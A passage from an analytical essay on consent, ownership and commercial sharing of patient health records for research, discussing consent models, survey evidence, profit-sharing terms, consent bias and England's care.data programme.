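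He also fears that research may widen the gap between rich and poor patients. Only 21 of the 1,556 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2004 were for malaria, tuberculosis or the most neglected tropical diseases, and a company with a patent may earn the most by setting a price that few can afford. This is his weakest example, because research on medical records did not create this pattern, and more research on poor patients' records might help to correct it.

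A registry can put pressure on people before anyone publishes a finding. *Informed consent and registry-based research* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) examines a register of ritual circumcisions that Denmark's health minister set up in 2013. Officials estimated that about 15 Jewish boys and 1,000 to 2,000 Muslim boys were circumcised each year. Doctors had to report each boy's national identity number, which links to health, education and employment registries. The register did not include religion, but a boy's name, his parents' immigration status and the timing of the operation would usually reveal it.

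In one poll, 74% of Danes wanted to prohibit childhood circumcision. Ploug and Holm argue that the circumcision register marked the practice as a problem and so might pressure families to give up part of their religion, even if researchers saw only anonymous data. A new minister halted the register in July 2015 because it lacked permission from the data protection agency, and the ministry later abandoned it. In December 2016, however, the ministry required doctors to report all male circumcisions to the national patient registry, which allows much the same research.

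Consent might have made a difference in the Danish case. If most of the 15 Jewish families had refused, researchers could have said little about Jewish circumcision, and a small community can organise its refusals. But an obese patient who refuses is no safer from the stigma than one who agrees, because researchers could still estimate the group's average health costs from the few who agree. Suppose a million people have a body mass index of 30 to 40 and their yearly health costs have a standard deviation of €10,000. The standard error of their average cost is €10,000 divided by the square root of the number of people studied. If 99.9% of them refused, the remaining 1,000 would still give a standard error of about €320, small enough to detect a difference of €1,400 if those 1,000 were typical.

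The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, then looked for the same pattern among its other customers to work out who was probably pregnant, though those women had told Target nothing about a pregnancy. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, by Nissenbaum and Solon Barocas in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the term "tyranny of the minority" for this use of some people's disclosures to infer facts about others.

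Ploug hopes that patients will persuade one another to refuse, but a study can go ahead even if only 0.1% of them consent. An ethics committee can stop or redesign a harmful study, and a law can forbid hospitals to turn people away because of the study's findings. Véliz thinks consent is necessary but insufficient, and argues that the best protection against unfair treatment in medicine is universal public healthcare, funded by taxes rather than by premiums based on personal data.

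### Four ways of asking

Consent is more useful for finding out which purposes a patient objects to. The main consent models differ in how well they do this and how much of the patient's time they take.

| Model | What the patient decides | How often | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether to take part in one study | Before every study | High for patients and researchers |
| Broad consent | Whether to allow a range of future studies, described in outline | Once | Low, but she may not foresee a use she would object to |
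| Dynamic consent | Which uses to allow, through an online account | Whenever she changes her settings or researchers ask about something new | Depends on her settings, and she has to keep logging in |
| Meta consent | For each type of data or research, whether researchers must ask every time, ask rarely, never ask or never use it | Once, with reminders to review her choices | A few minutes at first, then depends on her choices |

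If researchers used the woman's record in 200 studies a year and she spent four minutes on each request, specific consent would take her more than 13 hours a year. People who get too many requests may start to answer out of habit. To avoid this, Ploug and Holm propose meta consent and test it with a phone app in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017). Of the 1,000 Danes they invited, 221 completed the test, typically in about four and a half minutes.

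For research on patient records, 41% of participants wanted to be asked about every project, and another 41% were happy never to be asked. Only one person refused all such research. For commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked every time. Meta consent would therefore spare many patients the 13 hours, but two in five would choose to spend them. The true proportion may differ because most of the people invited did not take part.

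A common objection is that people seldom read consent forms, so the choices on them mean little. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied the real choices of 18,212 Australians who had genetic screening before or early in pregnancy. Participants could answer ten detailed questions about future research, but only 23.5% did, and the rest gave broad consent. Among those who used the main website and made no choices, 91% never opened the page with the questions.

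The low response was partly due to the website's design, not just indifference, because most participants had to find the page from a menu. Among 86 people who were asked the same questions during enrolment, 87% answered. Even a choice that most people ignore can matter a great deal to someone with an objection of conscience. There is less evidence for dynamic consent's main selling point, which is that patients can change their minds. Only 282 people changed an answer, and about 60% of the changes on the website came within an hour of the first choice.

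*Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* found that only 7 of the 75 studies it reviewed compared the consent models directly. *A Survey of U.S Adults’ Opinions* (Kaufman, Baker and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 2,601 American adults to see one of eight descriptions of a planned national health study. Under broad consent 64% said they would share their samples and information, compared with 72% under study-by-study consent, 73% under dynamic consent and 75% when they could choose permitted uses from a menu.

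Half of the descriptions also promised a website showing which studies were using people's information and what the results were. That promise nearly eliminated the differences between the models. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that much of what people want from control is to know what is happening with their information, which they can learn from a website in far less than 13 hours.

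People may be willing to share data under a consent model without preferring it. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public* surveyed 1,510 people, most of them volunteers in long-running studies. Of those surveyed, 42% wanted researchers to ask permission every time they shared data, 39% thought one request at the start was enough, and only 5% saw no need to ask.

Patients may not need long forms to express their wishes. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) asked 1,246 patients at two Californian medical centres what they would share and with whom, and the centres honoured their answers. Some patients chose among 18 categories of data and others among 59 items, but the extra detail made little difference. Who would receive the data mattered much more. Two-thirds of the patients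 would share everything with researchers at their own institution, while 47% refused to share with for-profit institutions.

*Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports that meta consent is weakened because nobody can foresee what later machine-learning projects will do with a record. Asking about recipients also partly avoids this problem, since a patient can still say whether she trusts companies with her record. Among the Australians who answered the detailed questions, 78% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 34% would let companies do so. One question about commercial use would take a few seconds and settle the point on which patients most often differ from the researchers who want their records.

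## Ownership, profit and sharing on public terms

Many patients would let a university use their records but not a company, so they object to the terms of sharing rather than to sharing itself. People who take the third position in the debate think the public should set those terms together. Citizens would decide which secondary uses to allow and insist that the benefits return to the people whose records made them possible. Individual patients would have less say than if researchers asked each of them, but companies would have to offer more than they often do now.

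### Solidarity

The political scientist Barbara Prainsack and the ethicist Alena Buyx developed the best-known version of this view. *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (Prainsack and Buyx, 2016) defines solidarity as "an enacted commitment to carry the 'costs'" of helping people whom one sees as similar in some relevant way. The costs may be money, time, effort or worry, and even giving up a seat on a bus counts. Solidarity differs from charity, in which someone with plenty gives to someone in need. A woman who once had kidney disease and shares her record to help other kidney patients sees them as people like herself, whatever their income or politics. She may also hope to benefit, as long as that is not her main reason.

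Prainsack and Buyx distinguish three levels of solidarity: help between individuals, help that has become normal within a group, and help that laws or contracts require, as in a tax-funded health service. They observe that such laws often grew out of help people already gave one another. This makes it doubtful that using records by default is solidarity. A patient who doesn't know that researchers use her record bears a small risk for others but has made no commitment to anyone.

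*A solidarity paradox* argues that future uses of health data are so open-ended that people can't tell who will benefit, or which vulnerable people they are supposed to be supporting. It also argues that the commercial data economy relies on the registers that welfare states built, but departs from the values that made people accept those registers.

Prainsack would attach conditions to each use of data instead of relying on goodwill. Prainsack (2024) sets out three aims: make data easier to use where the use has public value, prevent and reduce harm, and return commercial profits to the public. A use has public value if it will plausibly bring clear benefits to many people, to society as a whole or to future generations, without significant undue harm to any person or group. Benefits to disadvantaged people count for more. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (2026) concludes that governments should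 support uses with high value and low risk, and ban those with low value and high risk. Where both value and risk are high, Prainsack and Buyx would set up funds to help people harmed by data use.

The kidney study would easily pass this test, but the word "plausibly" is open to wide interpretation. Horn, Merchant and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships*, warn that companies may overpromise to get access for early-stage research, whose benefits nobody can yet predict.

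### Asking a jury of citizens

If a government alone applies the test, it may lose its social licence, meaning public acceptance of a practice beyond its being legal. The government had legal authority for care.data in England, but many patients and GPs did not accept the programme, and it was later shelved. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development?*, suggests a democratic process through which citizens could grant or withdraw a licence for particular AI projects. Price and Cohen (2019), in *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data*, want patient representatives to take part in the crucial decisions wherever researchers do not ask each patient for consent. These representatives could sit on a steering board, act as trustees of a charitable trust that holds the data, or join a citizens' jury.

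In a citizens' jury, members of the public question witnesses, discuss what they have heard and vote. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research*, held two such juries in the UK. They chose 34 people from 355 eligible applicants to reflect the country's demographics, and put 17 on each jury. Each jury met for three days and heard five expert witnesses, some of whom argued for or against using records for purposes beyond direct care. At the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using records for research. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 preferred opt-in and 3 would have used every record without any consent process. Over the three days, 17 jurors became more willing to share records for public benefit and 2 moved towards more patient control.

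Nearly all the jurors accepted the case for research after hearing it at length, but only three were prepared to do without consent altogether. This is better evidence for an opt-out than a quick poll would be, because the jurors had time to change their minds. But the result also depends on which witnesses the organisers chose and how they recruited the jurors. A BMJ blog post describes a paper on patient records for which eleven people who had answered an advertisement in the local press met on two successive weekends for discussions led by two academic ethicists. A group like that can turn up reasons the ethicists had missed, but its view should not be taken as the public's.

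Some patients would be outvoted even if the jury were perfectly representative. If a medical record belongs to a patient in the way her diary does, it is hard to see why a majority should decide who reads it. Supporters of public terms therefore often argue that the record never belonged to her alone.

### Who has a claim on a record

Ballantyne (2020), in *Do you, and should you, own your clinical data?*, compares a medical record with a diary. A patient who writes in her diary about an upset stomach produces the entry by herself. Her medical record also contains the work of a doctor, who took, interpreted and classified her history, and of other staff, who made the images and tested her blood. In a public health system, taxpayers pay for all of this. Ballantyne concludes that the patient has legitimate interests in how others use the record but does not own it exclusively. She thinks people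 who call the data "mine" often mean that they are connected to it, as in "my university", rather than that they own it, as in "my car".

Many people think it too obvious to need arguing that patients own their medical data. In *'It's not something you can take in your hands'*, an interview study of Swiss experts, some interviewees thought that data belong to the organisations that process them, and cited the labour involved. Those who thought that data belong to patients spoke more firmly but mostly gave no reason.

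The legal scholar Glenn Cohen, as Müller reports, offers a second argument for a public claim. Doctors learn from every patient they treat, and nobody thinks a doctor who has seen a hundred rashes needs those patients' permission to use the experience when treating the next patient. Cohen calls this experience "little data". He sees a large database as the same thing on a bigger scale, a by-product of care that belongs to whoever provides the care.

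Müller replies that a doctor's memories stay in one person's head, whereas many people can access a database, take it outside the confidential relationship and combine it with other data to identify patients. Cohen's comparison therefore suits a hospital that studies its own records to improve its treatment, fits analysis in a secure research environment fairly well, and hardly fits a sale to a data company.

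Müller also points out that the argument from work and money would support private companies' claims as much as the state's. Google and the genetic testing company 23andMe spend a great deal on collecting health data, so by the same reasoning they would own what they collect. If only public money creates a public claim, the argument does not cover a privately funded American hospital. Paying for a service also does not usually entitle the payer to the information it produces. For example, an employer who pays for a worker's counselling does not gain a right to read the counsellor's notes.

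The health lawyer Jonathan Montgomery objects that the raw facts come from the patient's body. A laboratory measures her creatinine, but her kidneys determine the result. Müller takes this to show that nobody else can easily claim exclusive rights over the record. Liddell, Simon and Lucassen (2021), in *Patient data ownership*, argue that there would be no information without the patient and almost none without the professionals.

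If neither the patient nor her clinicians could have made the record alone, neither can claim all of it on the ground of having made it. But the patient's strongest interest in the record doesn't depend on who made it. She can lose her job over a positive HIV test even if she only gave the blood sample. Co-production is therefore a good reason to reject exclusive ownership by patients, but not to ignore what they want.

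### Would ownership help?

A country could still decide to give patients property rights because of what the rights would achieve. Jones and Tonetti's economic model, for example, favours letting consumers sell their data. The American lawyer Barbara Evans doubts that property would do much for privacy or for research. Evans (2011), in *Much Ado About Data Ownership*, begins with privacy:

1. Owners do not have absolute control over their property. The state can use it without consent or payment to protect public health.
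2. The state can also take property for public use if it pays the market price, and American courts have let it hand such property to private companies.
3. The market price of a record that a patient refuses to sell is arguably zero, because the law does not compensate people for emotional attachment.
4. An owner would therefore end up with roughly what patients already have, which is a right to consent with exceptions for public health and research.

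She compares an ethics committee that waives consent to a nineteenth-century railway company with delegated power to take land. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expects ownership to give patients a veto, but it is less convincing about the commercial trade in data. A US laboratory can now sell de-identified results for marketing without asking anyone. If patients owned those results, they could at least demand that a court or official first find some public use.

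Evans then considers two proposals for using ownership to build better databases. Mark Hall and Kevin Schulman would let patients license their records to a trusted intermediary, which would assemble each patient's scattered files and could sell access on her terms. The histories would be complete, but only patients who agreed would be included. Marc Rodwin would have the public own de-identified data. Every clinic and hospital would report these data to a national database, each using its own tracking numbers.

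To show what is wrong with Rodwin's plan, Evans imagines a patient, Mary Smith. Dr Brown prescribes Vioxx for her arthritis. Two months later Smith has a stroke, and Central Hospital treats her. Six months later Dr Brown sees her again about a skinned knee. In the national database, she is number 13275 in Dr Brown's records and number 999345 in the hospital's. Nothing connects the two numbers, so researchers could find an association between Vioxx and skinned knees but not between Vioxx and strokes.

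Evans says that records cannot be joined after each facility has removed the identifiers. That is true of Rodwin's plan, but giving each patient the same code everywhere would fix it, as US data companies and OpenSAFELY already do. Evans is still right on the broader point that raw records are like iron ore, and owning the ore does not build a ship. Somebody has to link the records, check them and make sure they represent the population.

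Evans would rather argue about what the data are for than about who owns them. US rules let an ethics committee waive consent without finding that the study will benefit the public, and she wants the law to require a public use. Liddell and colleagues also recommend relying less on property. They propose clear limits on who may use patient data and how, and would give the people affected a say.

### When the gain goes elsewhere

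The economic case for sharing assumed that the benefits of research reach other patients. In the example of a million patients, each shared record produced £50 of health benefits and cost its owner £10. Suppose a company turns the records into a treatment and captures £45 of every £50 through its price. Each patient then gives up £10 and gets back £5. The total gain, including the company's profit, is still £40 per record, but the patients are worse off than if nobody had shared. They gain overall only if more than a fifth of the benefit reaches them.

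High prices mostly move the benefit from patients to shareholders, although patients who cannot get the treatment lose it entirely. A patent has this effect for a limited time. Exclusive access to the data can do more lasting damage because it prevents discoveries, even when the holder would lose only its advantage over competitors by sharing. Price and Cohen cite Myriad Genetics, which tested women for BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad kept its database of gene sequences and medical histories to itself. As a result, other laboratories more often found variants they could not interpret, and nobody could combine Myriad's data with theirs to produce a better test. Price and Cohen add that firms can use patients' privacy as an excuse for such secrecy.

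The American trade in de-identified records shows how far the uses can drift from research. The Century Foundation gives the following figures from around the end of 2016:

| Company | What it held or was worth |
|---|---|
| IBM Watson Health | Records on 215 million patients, acquired with the company Truven |
| Blue Health Intelligence | Data on 165 million people, going back to 2005 |
| Symphony Health | 90% of all US prescriptions |
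| QuintilesIMS | A stock market value of about $20 billion |

QuintilesIMS has since become IQVIA, and IBM has sold its health data business. Liddell and colleagues cite a forecast that the worldwide value of health data would reach $34 billion by 2022, growing by 22% a year.

Some buyers use medical data to study side effects, but a large part of the business is helping companies sell their products. Prescription data can include the doctor's name, so a drug company's representatives know what each doctor prescribes before they visit. Several New England states banned this, and the Supreme Court overturned the bans as restrictions on free speech. Marketers also use de-identified records to learn what kinds of people tend to have a condition, then look for similar people in consumer files that include names. One firm's profile of people likely to have high blood pressure described professionals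 aged 55 to 70 with graduate degrees and an interest in art, travel and home furnishings.

Brookings' *Who should profit from the sale of patient data?* reports that patient groups want a fair share of the profits. Each patient's share would be small, since the entire market value of QuintilesIMS, including its other businesses, came to less than $40 for each of its half a billion files. *Patient data for commercial companies?* (Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues, 2023) rejects the claim because patients do almost no extra work when a company reuses their data, and because the return in a publicly funded system should go to the public.

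Surveys consistently find that fewer people will share their medical data with companies than with universities, but the size of the gap varies widely. Winkler and colleagues cite a representative German study in which 97% supported sharing for academic research and 17% for commercial research. Other German studies found smaller gaps, and in Australia and the UK between 50% and 60% of people accepted commercial use. Many refusals seem to be conditional, since 44% of those in the UK study who would not share with companies had earlier agreed that companies should do the research if it would not otherwise happen.

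Horn and colleagues report that distrust of commercial access is higher in countries with well-funded public health systems, where people expect more of the state. They also describe a small interview study in Israel whose participants gave their DNA "with eyes shut", trusting neither the state nor companies to use it well but hoping some good would come of it. So high participation is weak evidence that people approve of the terms.

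### What companies could give back

Winkler and colleagues hold that companies have a right to choose their research but no right to patients' data. They would let each patient accept or refuse commercial use separately from everything else, and would let the public attach conditions. They would open access to all companies on equal terms, since one company's use takes nothing away from another's.

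A hypothetical project shows how the possible terms differ. A company would spend £20 million on research with an even chance of success. A successful product would earn £60 million, so the company's average profit would be £10 million. Any one of the first four terms in the table would take half of that.

| Term | What comes back | Company's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee of £5 million | £5 million, even if the research fails | £5 million |
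| Royalty of one sixth of earnings | £10 million if the product succeeds, otherwise nothing | £5 million |
| One sixth of the company's shares | The same as the royalty if this is its only product | £5 million |
| Price reduction worth £10 million | Buyers save £10 million if the product succeeds | £5 million |
| No patent, so that copying cuts earnings to £20 million | Anyone may make the product, if it ever exists | A loss of £10 million |
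| Non-profit steward, such as a charitable trust | Control over who uses the data and on what terms | Depends on the terms it sets |

A fee is simple, and ICT&health's *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* suggests pooling such levies in national or EU funds for public health. But a small firm may not have £5 million to pay one before it has sold anything. Royalties and shares let it pay later, but the health service then takes on some of the risk. They also give the health service a financial interest in high prices. If the health service is the only buyer, a royalty just returns some of its own money.

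Lower prices do more for the patients who need the product, and more of them may get it, but they are hard to enforce. Winkler and colleagues would temporarily bar companies that overcharge from using more data, but advise against legal penalties because they expect public pressure to be enough for most companies. That seems optimistic, and a company that has finished developing its product may not need more data.

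In this example, banning patents, as Ballantyne and Schaefer propose, would stop the project unless taxpayers funded it. Requiring the company to register its study and publish the results would cost much less. Competitors would learn something, but the company could still sell its product, and other researchers would not waste money repeating a failed study.

Companies need to know the terms in advance, whatever they are. Pearson (2026), a data scientist at NHS England writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Balancing Intellectual Property & Innovation* that industry will not invest in British data partnerships if ownership of the results, licensing and benefit-sharing are uncertain. In the invented project, a company that feared a later demand for half its earnings would expect to lose £5 million and would not start, even if the health service intended to ask for only a sixth.

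During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Liddell and colleagues, private technology companies charged the NHS £1 for a health data storage deal and gained the ability to test and develop AI models on NHS data. The companies provided a service instead of paying for access. Whether this was a good bargain depends on what the models turned out to be worth, which the public cannot judge from the £1 price. A royalty on later products would have tied the NHS's return to that value.

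Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds genetic and health data, relies more on controlling access. Approved researchers from companies and universities use its secure research environment, which Horn and colleagues compare to a reading library. Genomics England admits only research with certain aims, such as finding new treatments, and publishes a list of the uses and industries it rejects. These rules keep out marketers but do not make the resulting drugs affordable. Checking what companies do with their access also costs money that could have gone to research.

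Horn and colleagues discuss giving public health systems preferential access to products developed with their data. This is a fair return to the patients who contributed, but it could leave out people who have nothing to trade. For example, a kidney drug developed from English records would work just as well for patients in a country too poor to keep medical records. *Health data sovereignty* (2026) accepts that communities may make sharing conditional on getting something back, but argues that they may still need to share out of solidarity with people who can't offer anything in return.

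## What happens to the data when patients are asked and when they are not

Researchers can learn only from the records they get and from what patients have told their doctors. Porsdam Mann and colleagues fear that asking for consent leaves gaps in the data that make results wrong. Ploug fears that using records without asking makes patients trust their doctors less, so that they say less and the records become less accurate. Both are claims about how people behave, and researchers have tested the first much more thoroughly.

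### When refusals distort a result

Consent bias does not always arise when people who agree to share their records differ from those who refuse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients who take a drug suffer a kidney injury, compared with 100 of 10,000 similar patients who don't take it. The drug doubles the risk. The table shows what researchers would find if they could use only the records of patients who agreed.

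| Who agrees | Records | Injured, takers | Injured, non-takers | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | Doubles the risk |
| Half of every group | 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | Doubles the risk |
| 40% of takers, 80% of non-takers | 12,000 | 2.0% | 1.0% | Doubles the risk |
| 50% of injured patients, 80% of the rest | 15,910 | 1.3% | 0.6% | Doubles the risk |
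| 40% of injured takers, 80% of everyone else | 15,920 | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |
| All injured takers, 50% of everyone else | 10,100 | 3.9% | 1.0% | Almost quadruples the risk |

Losing half of every group only widens the margin of error. The comparison also holds if people who take the drug are more reluctant to share their data than people who don't. If injured patients are more reluctant, researchers will underestimate how common the injury is, but they will still see that the drug doubles it. The comparison goes wrong when injured patients who took the drug are unusually reluctant or keen, perhaps because they blame the drug and are angry with the doctor who prescribed it. A study can then miss the harm completely even with 80% of patients taking part, while a study without this problem might get it right with 50%.

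For an injury this rare, the ratio of the two risks is almost the same as the odds ratio, for which there is a simple rule:

apparent odds ratio = true odds ratio × (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

Here a, b, c and d are the shares of people who agree among injured takers, uninjured takers, injured non-takers and uninjured non-takers, respectively. If 40% of injured takers and 80% of each other group agree, the correction is 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or one half, and a doubled risk looks like no increase in risk. Researchers who have only the records of people who agreed cannot work out a, b, c or d.

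### How many patients agree

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their records. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, with rates in individual studies ranging from 36.6% to 92.9%. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a later review, with 21 more studies, in which about half of patients agreed.

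The most recent review, *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), found an average consent rate of 84% across 13 studies that used opt-in. But three large studies supplied more than four-fifths of the patients, and the median rate across the 13 was 66%, close to the 2009 figure.

Consent rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. When staff asked in person or by telephone, 85.5% of people agreed, and when people were asked as part of registering at a hospital or starting treatment, 90% did. By post, 56.5% agreed. Reminders help, though less than the review suggests. It gives a rate of 75.5% for postal studies that sent reminders, but the numbers in its table work out at 61%, compared with 53% for postal studies that sent none. People were also more likely to give broad consent (90%) than consent to a single study (79%).

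Most of the patients whom researchers lose never reply to the request for consent. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023) report in *REPRESENT* that Geneva's university hospital wrote to 44,819 former inpatients asking for general consent to research. Only 23% signed, while 6% refused, 7% had died or moved, and 64% never replied. The balance between refusal and silence varies by place. *Ethical issues in implementation research* compares two studies of family doctors' patients, one American and one British, with similar consent rates of 67% and 61%. A quarter of the Americans refused and 8% did not respond, while 7% of the British refused and 32% did not respond.

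The best test of what it means when people don't reply comes from South Australia. Researchers there wanted to link babies' vaccination records to hospital records, and randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to two groups. One group received a letter asking for consent, and the other received a letter saying that the researchers would go ahead unless the mother objected. According to de Man and colleagues, 21% agreed in the opt-in group, while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out. If about 4% of mothers in each group objected, then roughly three-quarters of the mothers did not mind enough to refuse or care enough to post a form, so whether their babies' records could be linked depended on which letter they received.

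The opt-out default, which brought in three-quarters of the mothers, also changed which mothers were in the study. Under opt-in, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers in the highest income band were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Under opt-out, neither education nor income made a significant difference. Opt-out increases participation less when a study also asks patients to do something. In a randomised trial of the two approaches for a study of angina that required a clinic visit, 38% of patients attended under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, which suggests that opt-in left out sicker patients.

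### Who goes missing

Kho and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the kinds of people who refused, which makes it harder for researchers to allow for them. Sixteen of the studies they reviewed reported patients' ages, and seven of these found no difference between those who took part and those who did not. Women were more likely than men to agree in two studies and less likely in four. All six studies that reported health found a difference, but participants were sicker or more disabled than non-participants in two and less disabled in two others.

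Even within one hospital, consent rates can vary by illness. Patients in Geneva who signed had more illnesses than those who never replied, and about 40% of cancer patients signed, but only a fifth of patients with dementia or a drug problem did. A dementia study limited to patients who signed would therefore miss most of the hospital's patients with dementia. At an American community practice in the late 1990s, refusals were most common among patients who came about their mental health, an injury or their eyes, according to *The impact of requiring patient authorization* (1998).

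Ploug fairly objects that differences in age or income do not show that a study reached the wrong answer, and several rows of the kidney table confirm this. To show that the answer was wrong, researchers need to know the outcomes of people who did not agree, and they seldom do.

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, studied the records of men having a first prostate biopsy at a veterans' hospital in North Carolina. The hospital's ethics board let them do this without asking the men for consent. Over the same years, a second study asked those men to sign a consent form, give blood and fill in questionnaires, so the team could compare the men who signed with the men who didn't.

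| | Signed (1,238 men) | Did not sign (964 men) | All 2,202 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Any prostate cancer | 58% | 69% | 63% |
| High-grade cancer | 34% | 45% | 39% |

A study of the signers alone would have put the share with cancer five percentage points too low, and their racial mix would not have revealed the error. It might also have distorted the comparison between Black men and others. Signers had 0.50 times the odds of cancer that non-signers had among non-Black men, but 0.72 times among Black men. The odds ratio for cancer between Black men and others was therefore about 1.4 times as large among signers as among non-signers, though this difference could be due to chance.

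Some of these men may have been avoiding a needle and a questionnaire but would have let researchers read their records. The paper's main result is that signers had 0.41 times the odds of cancer after adjustment for age and other factors. This is hard to reconcile with its separate adjusted figures of 0.53 for non-Black men and 0.78 for Black men. A combined figure would normally fall between those two, so the raw percentages in the table are safer to use.

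De Man and colleagues report that a New Zealand breast cancer register lacked consent from only about 10% of women with invasive cancer, some of whom may never have received the form. But the cancer had spread in 13% of the women without consent, compared with 3% of those who agreed. By these figures, leaving out the women without consent would exclude about a third of all those whose cancer had spread. A doctor who estimated a new patient's chances from the consenting women alone would be too optimistic.

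In Canada, patients who agreed to join a national stroke register had significantly lower death rates than those who did not. The organisers gave up follow-up surveys, and later stopped seeking written consent and used de-identified records under a waiver. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports that a hospital-based register in Canada, probably the same one, spent a quarter of its budget on seeking consent and enrolled only 50.6% of patients.

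### The quarrel over how large the bias is

Rothstein and Shoben (2013) argue in *Does Consent Bias Research?* that the problem is overstated, because the bias is usually small, common statistical methods can usually account for it, and any remaining error is acceptable for the sake of ethical research. They illustrate this with an imaginary study of whether blood donors exercise more than other people. In it, 90% of donors and 70% of non-donors consent, as do 90% of people who exercise and 60% of those who don't.

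Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that the bias is small in the scenarios Rothstein and Shoben calculate, but point out that these are only a few of those possible. In a reply, Rolf Groenwold and two co-authors showed that the same imaginary study could have a wide range of biases, many of them extremely high. An invented population of 6,000 people shows why. Half of them give blood, and two-thirds of both donors and non-donors exercise, so there is no link between giving blood and exercising. Both patterns of consent below match Rothstein and Shoben's four percentages exactly.

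| Group | People | Agree, pattern A | Agree, pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors who exercise | 2,000 | 100% | 90% |
| Donors who don't | 1,000 | 70% | 90% |
| Non-donors who exercise | 2,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Non-donors who don't | 1,000 | 50% | 30% |

Under pattern A, researchers would find that 74% of donors and 76% of non-donors exercise, which is nearly right. Under pattern B, they would find 67% and 86%, and might wrongly conclude that giving blood discourages exercise. Pattern B is plausible because it requires only that people who neither give blood nor exercise are also bad at returning forms.

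Statistical correction works when researchers know what made people refuse. If half the patients over 80 agree and all the younger ones do, researchers can count each consenting older patient twice. This assumes that the over-80s who agreed resemble those who didn't, but in New Zealand the missing patients had more advanced disease. Kho and colleagues suggest collecting a few important facts about every eligible patient, so that researchers can check for such differences in time to change how they recruit. This is sensible, but it means using a little information from the records of people who have not agreed. Geneva's hospital would not allow even that for patients who had actively refused, so the study there had to leave them out.

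Rothstein and Shoben's confidence is reasonable for many comparisons, such as whether one drug is more dangerous than another, because only an unlucky combination of refusals would bias them. It is much less reasonable for figures such as how many people have a disease or how long they survive, which become biased whenever sick people are more or less willing to consent than healthy ones. Ploug also asks for evidence that biased results reach clinical practice and hurt someone, which is a lot to demand, since a doctor who follows a biased study has no way of noticing the bias. Still, nobody has shown how often this happens, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write as if requiring consent will always distort results.

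### Registers that need every case

Cancer registers are the clearest example of research that depends on counting. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that when Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70%, and research on the registry then stopped. They take the figure from Verity and Nicoll's *Consent, confidentiality, and the threat to public health surveillance* (2002). Researchers cannot correct for such a loss by multiplying the remaining cases by three, because the share recorded may change from year to year. If 1,000 people a year develop cancer and the register records 30% of them one year and 33% the next, it will show cases rising by a tenth even though the true number has not changed.

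Hamburg is an extreme case. In 2002 British doctors and computer scientists argued in the *British Medical Journal* about how requiring consent would affect cancer registers in the UK. Gavin and co-authors had estimated that 4 to 14% of records would be lost, partly because some patients deny that they have the disease and doctors can hardly ask them for consent to register it. In *The Risks of Making Assumptions about Consent* (2002), Fisher and colleagues opposed compulsory collection and asked why its advocates stopped at cancer when the same arguments apply to any disease that researchers might study through records. In *Response to Fleur Fisher and colleagues* (2002), the advocates called their estimate a minimum because it left out the difficulty of obtaining and documenting consent. They cited a small register of cerebral palsy in Northern Ireland that had lost 32 to 40% of its data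 after it had to ask for consent.

A partial answer to Fisher and colleagues' question is that a register is meant to count every case, whereas a sample is often enough to study a drug's side effects. This is a better argument for compulsory inclusion in a few registers than for using every record for every purpose.

Finland has never asked patients for permission to register their cancers. *Confidentiality in the cancer registry*, written in the early 1990s, describes a national register, begun in 1953, to which hospitals, doctors and laboratories must by law report every cancer. Scientists who want data with names attached need permission from the Ministry of Health. Patients could not see their own entries, on the grounds that nobody was allowed to use the register to make decisions about them. The data had a reputation for high quality. Compulsory reporting was probably not the only reason,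 since a register that receives reports of the same tumour from a surgeon and a laboratory can use one to fill gaps in the other.

West Germany's registers, by contrast, needed patients' consent at the time. Doctors and dentists in Germany now have to report the cancers they diagnose or treat to their state's register, and *Regional outcome disparities in German head and neck cancer patients* notes that patients' consent is not required.

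### England's three controversies

When the government launched care.data in England in 2013, it relied on patients not objecting. Hospitals already sent records for central collection, and the programme would have added records from GPs, whom patients see far more often. The main public announcement was a leaflet, *Better information means better care*, which was supposed to reach 99% of households. A BBC poll found that fewer than a third had received it, and an official oversight panel judged it unfit for purpose. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the programme's failure to poor communication, including the lack of a national television campaign or press conference. Another analysis they cite found that care.data went against what people expected of their GPs and left them unsure that the programme was for the public good, problems that a better leaflet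 would not have solved.

In 2021 the government tried again with a scheme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. According to James Frith, a health minister, the scheme raised the share of people with a national opt-out from below 1% to above 5%. Five per cent of England's population is nearly 3 million people. The government put the scheme on hold.

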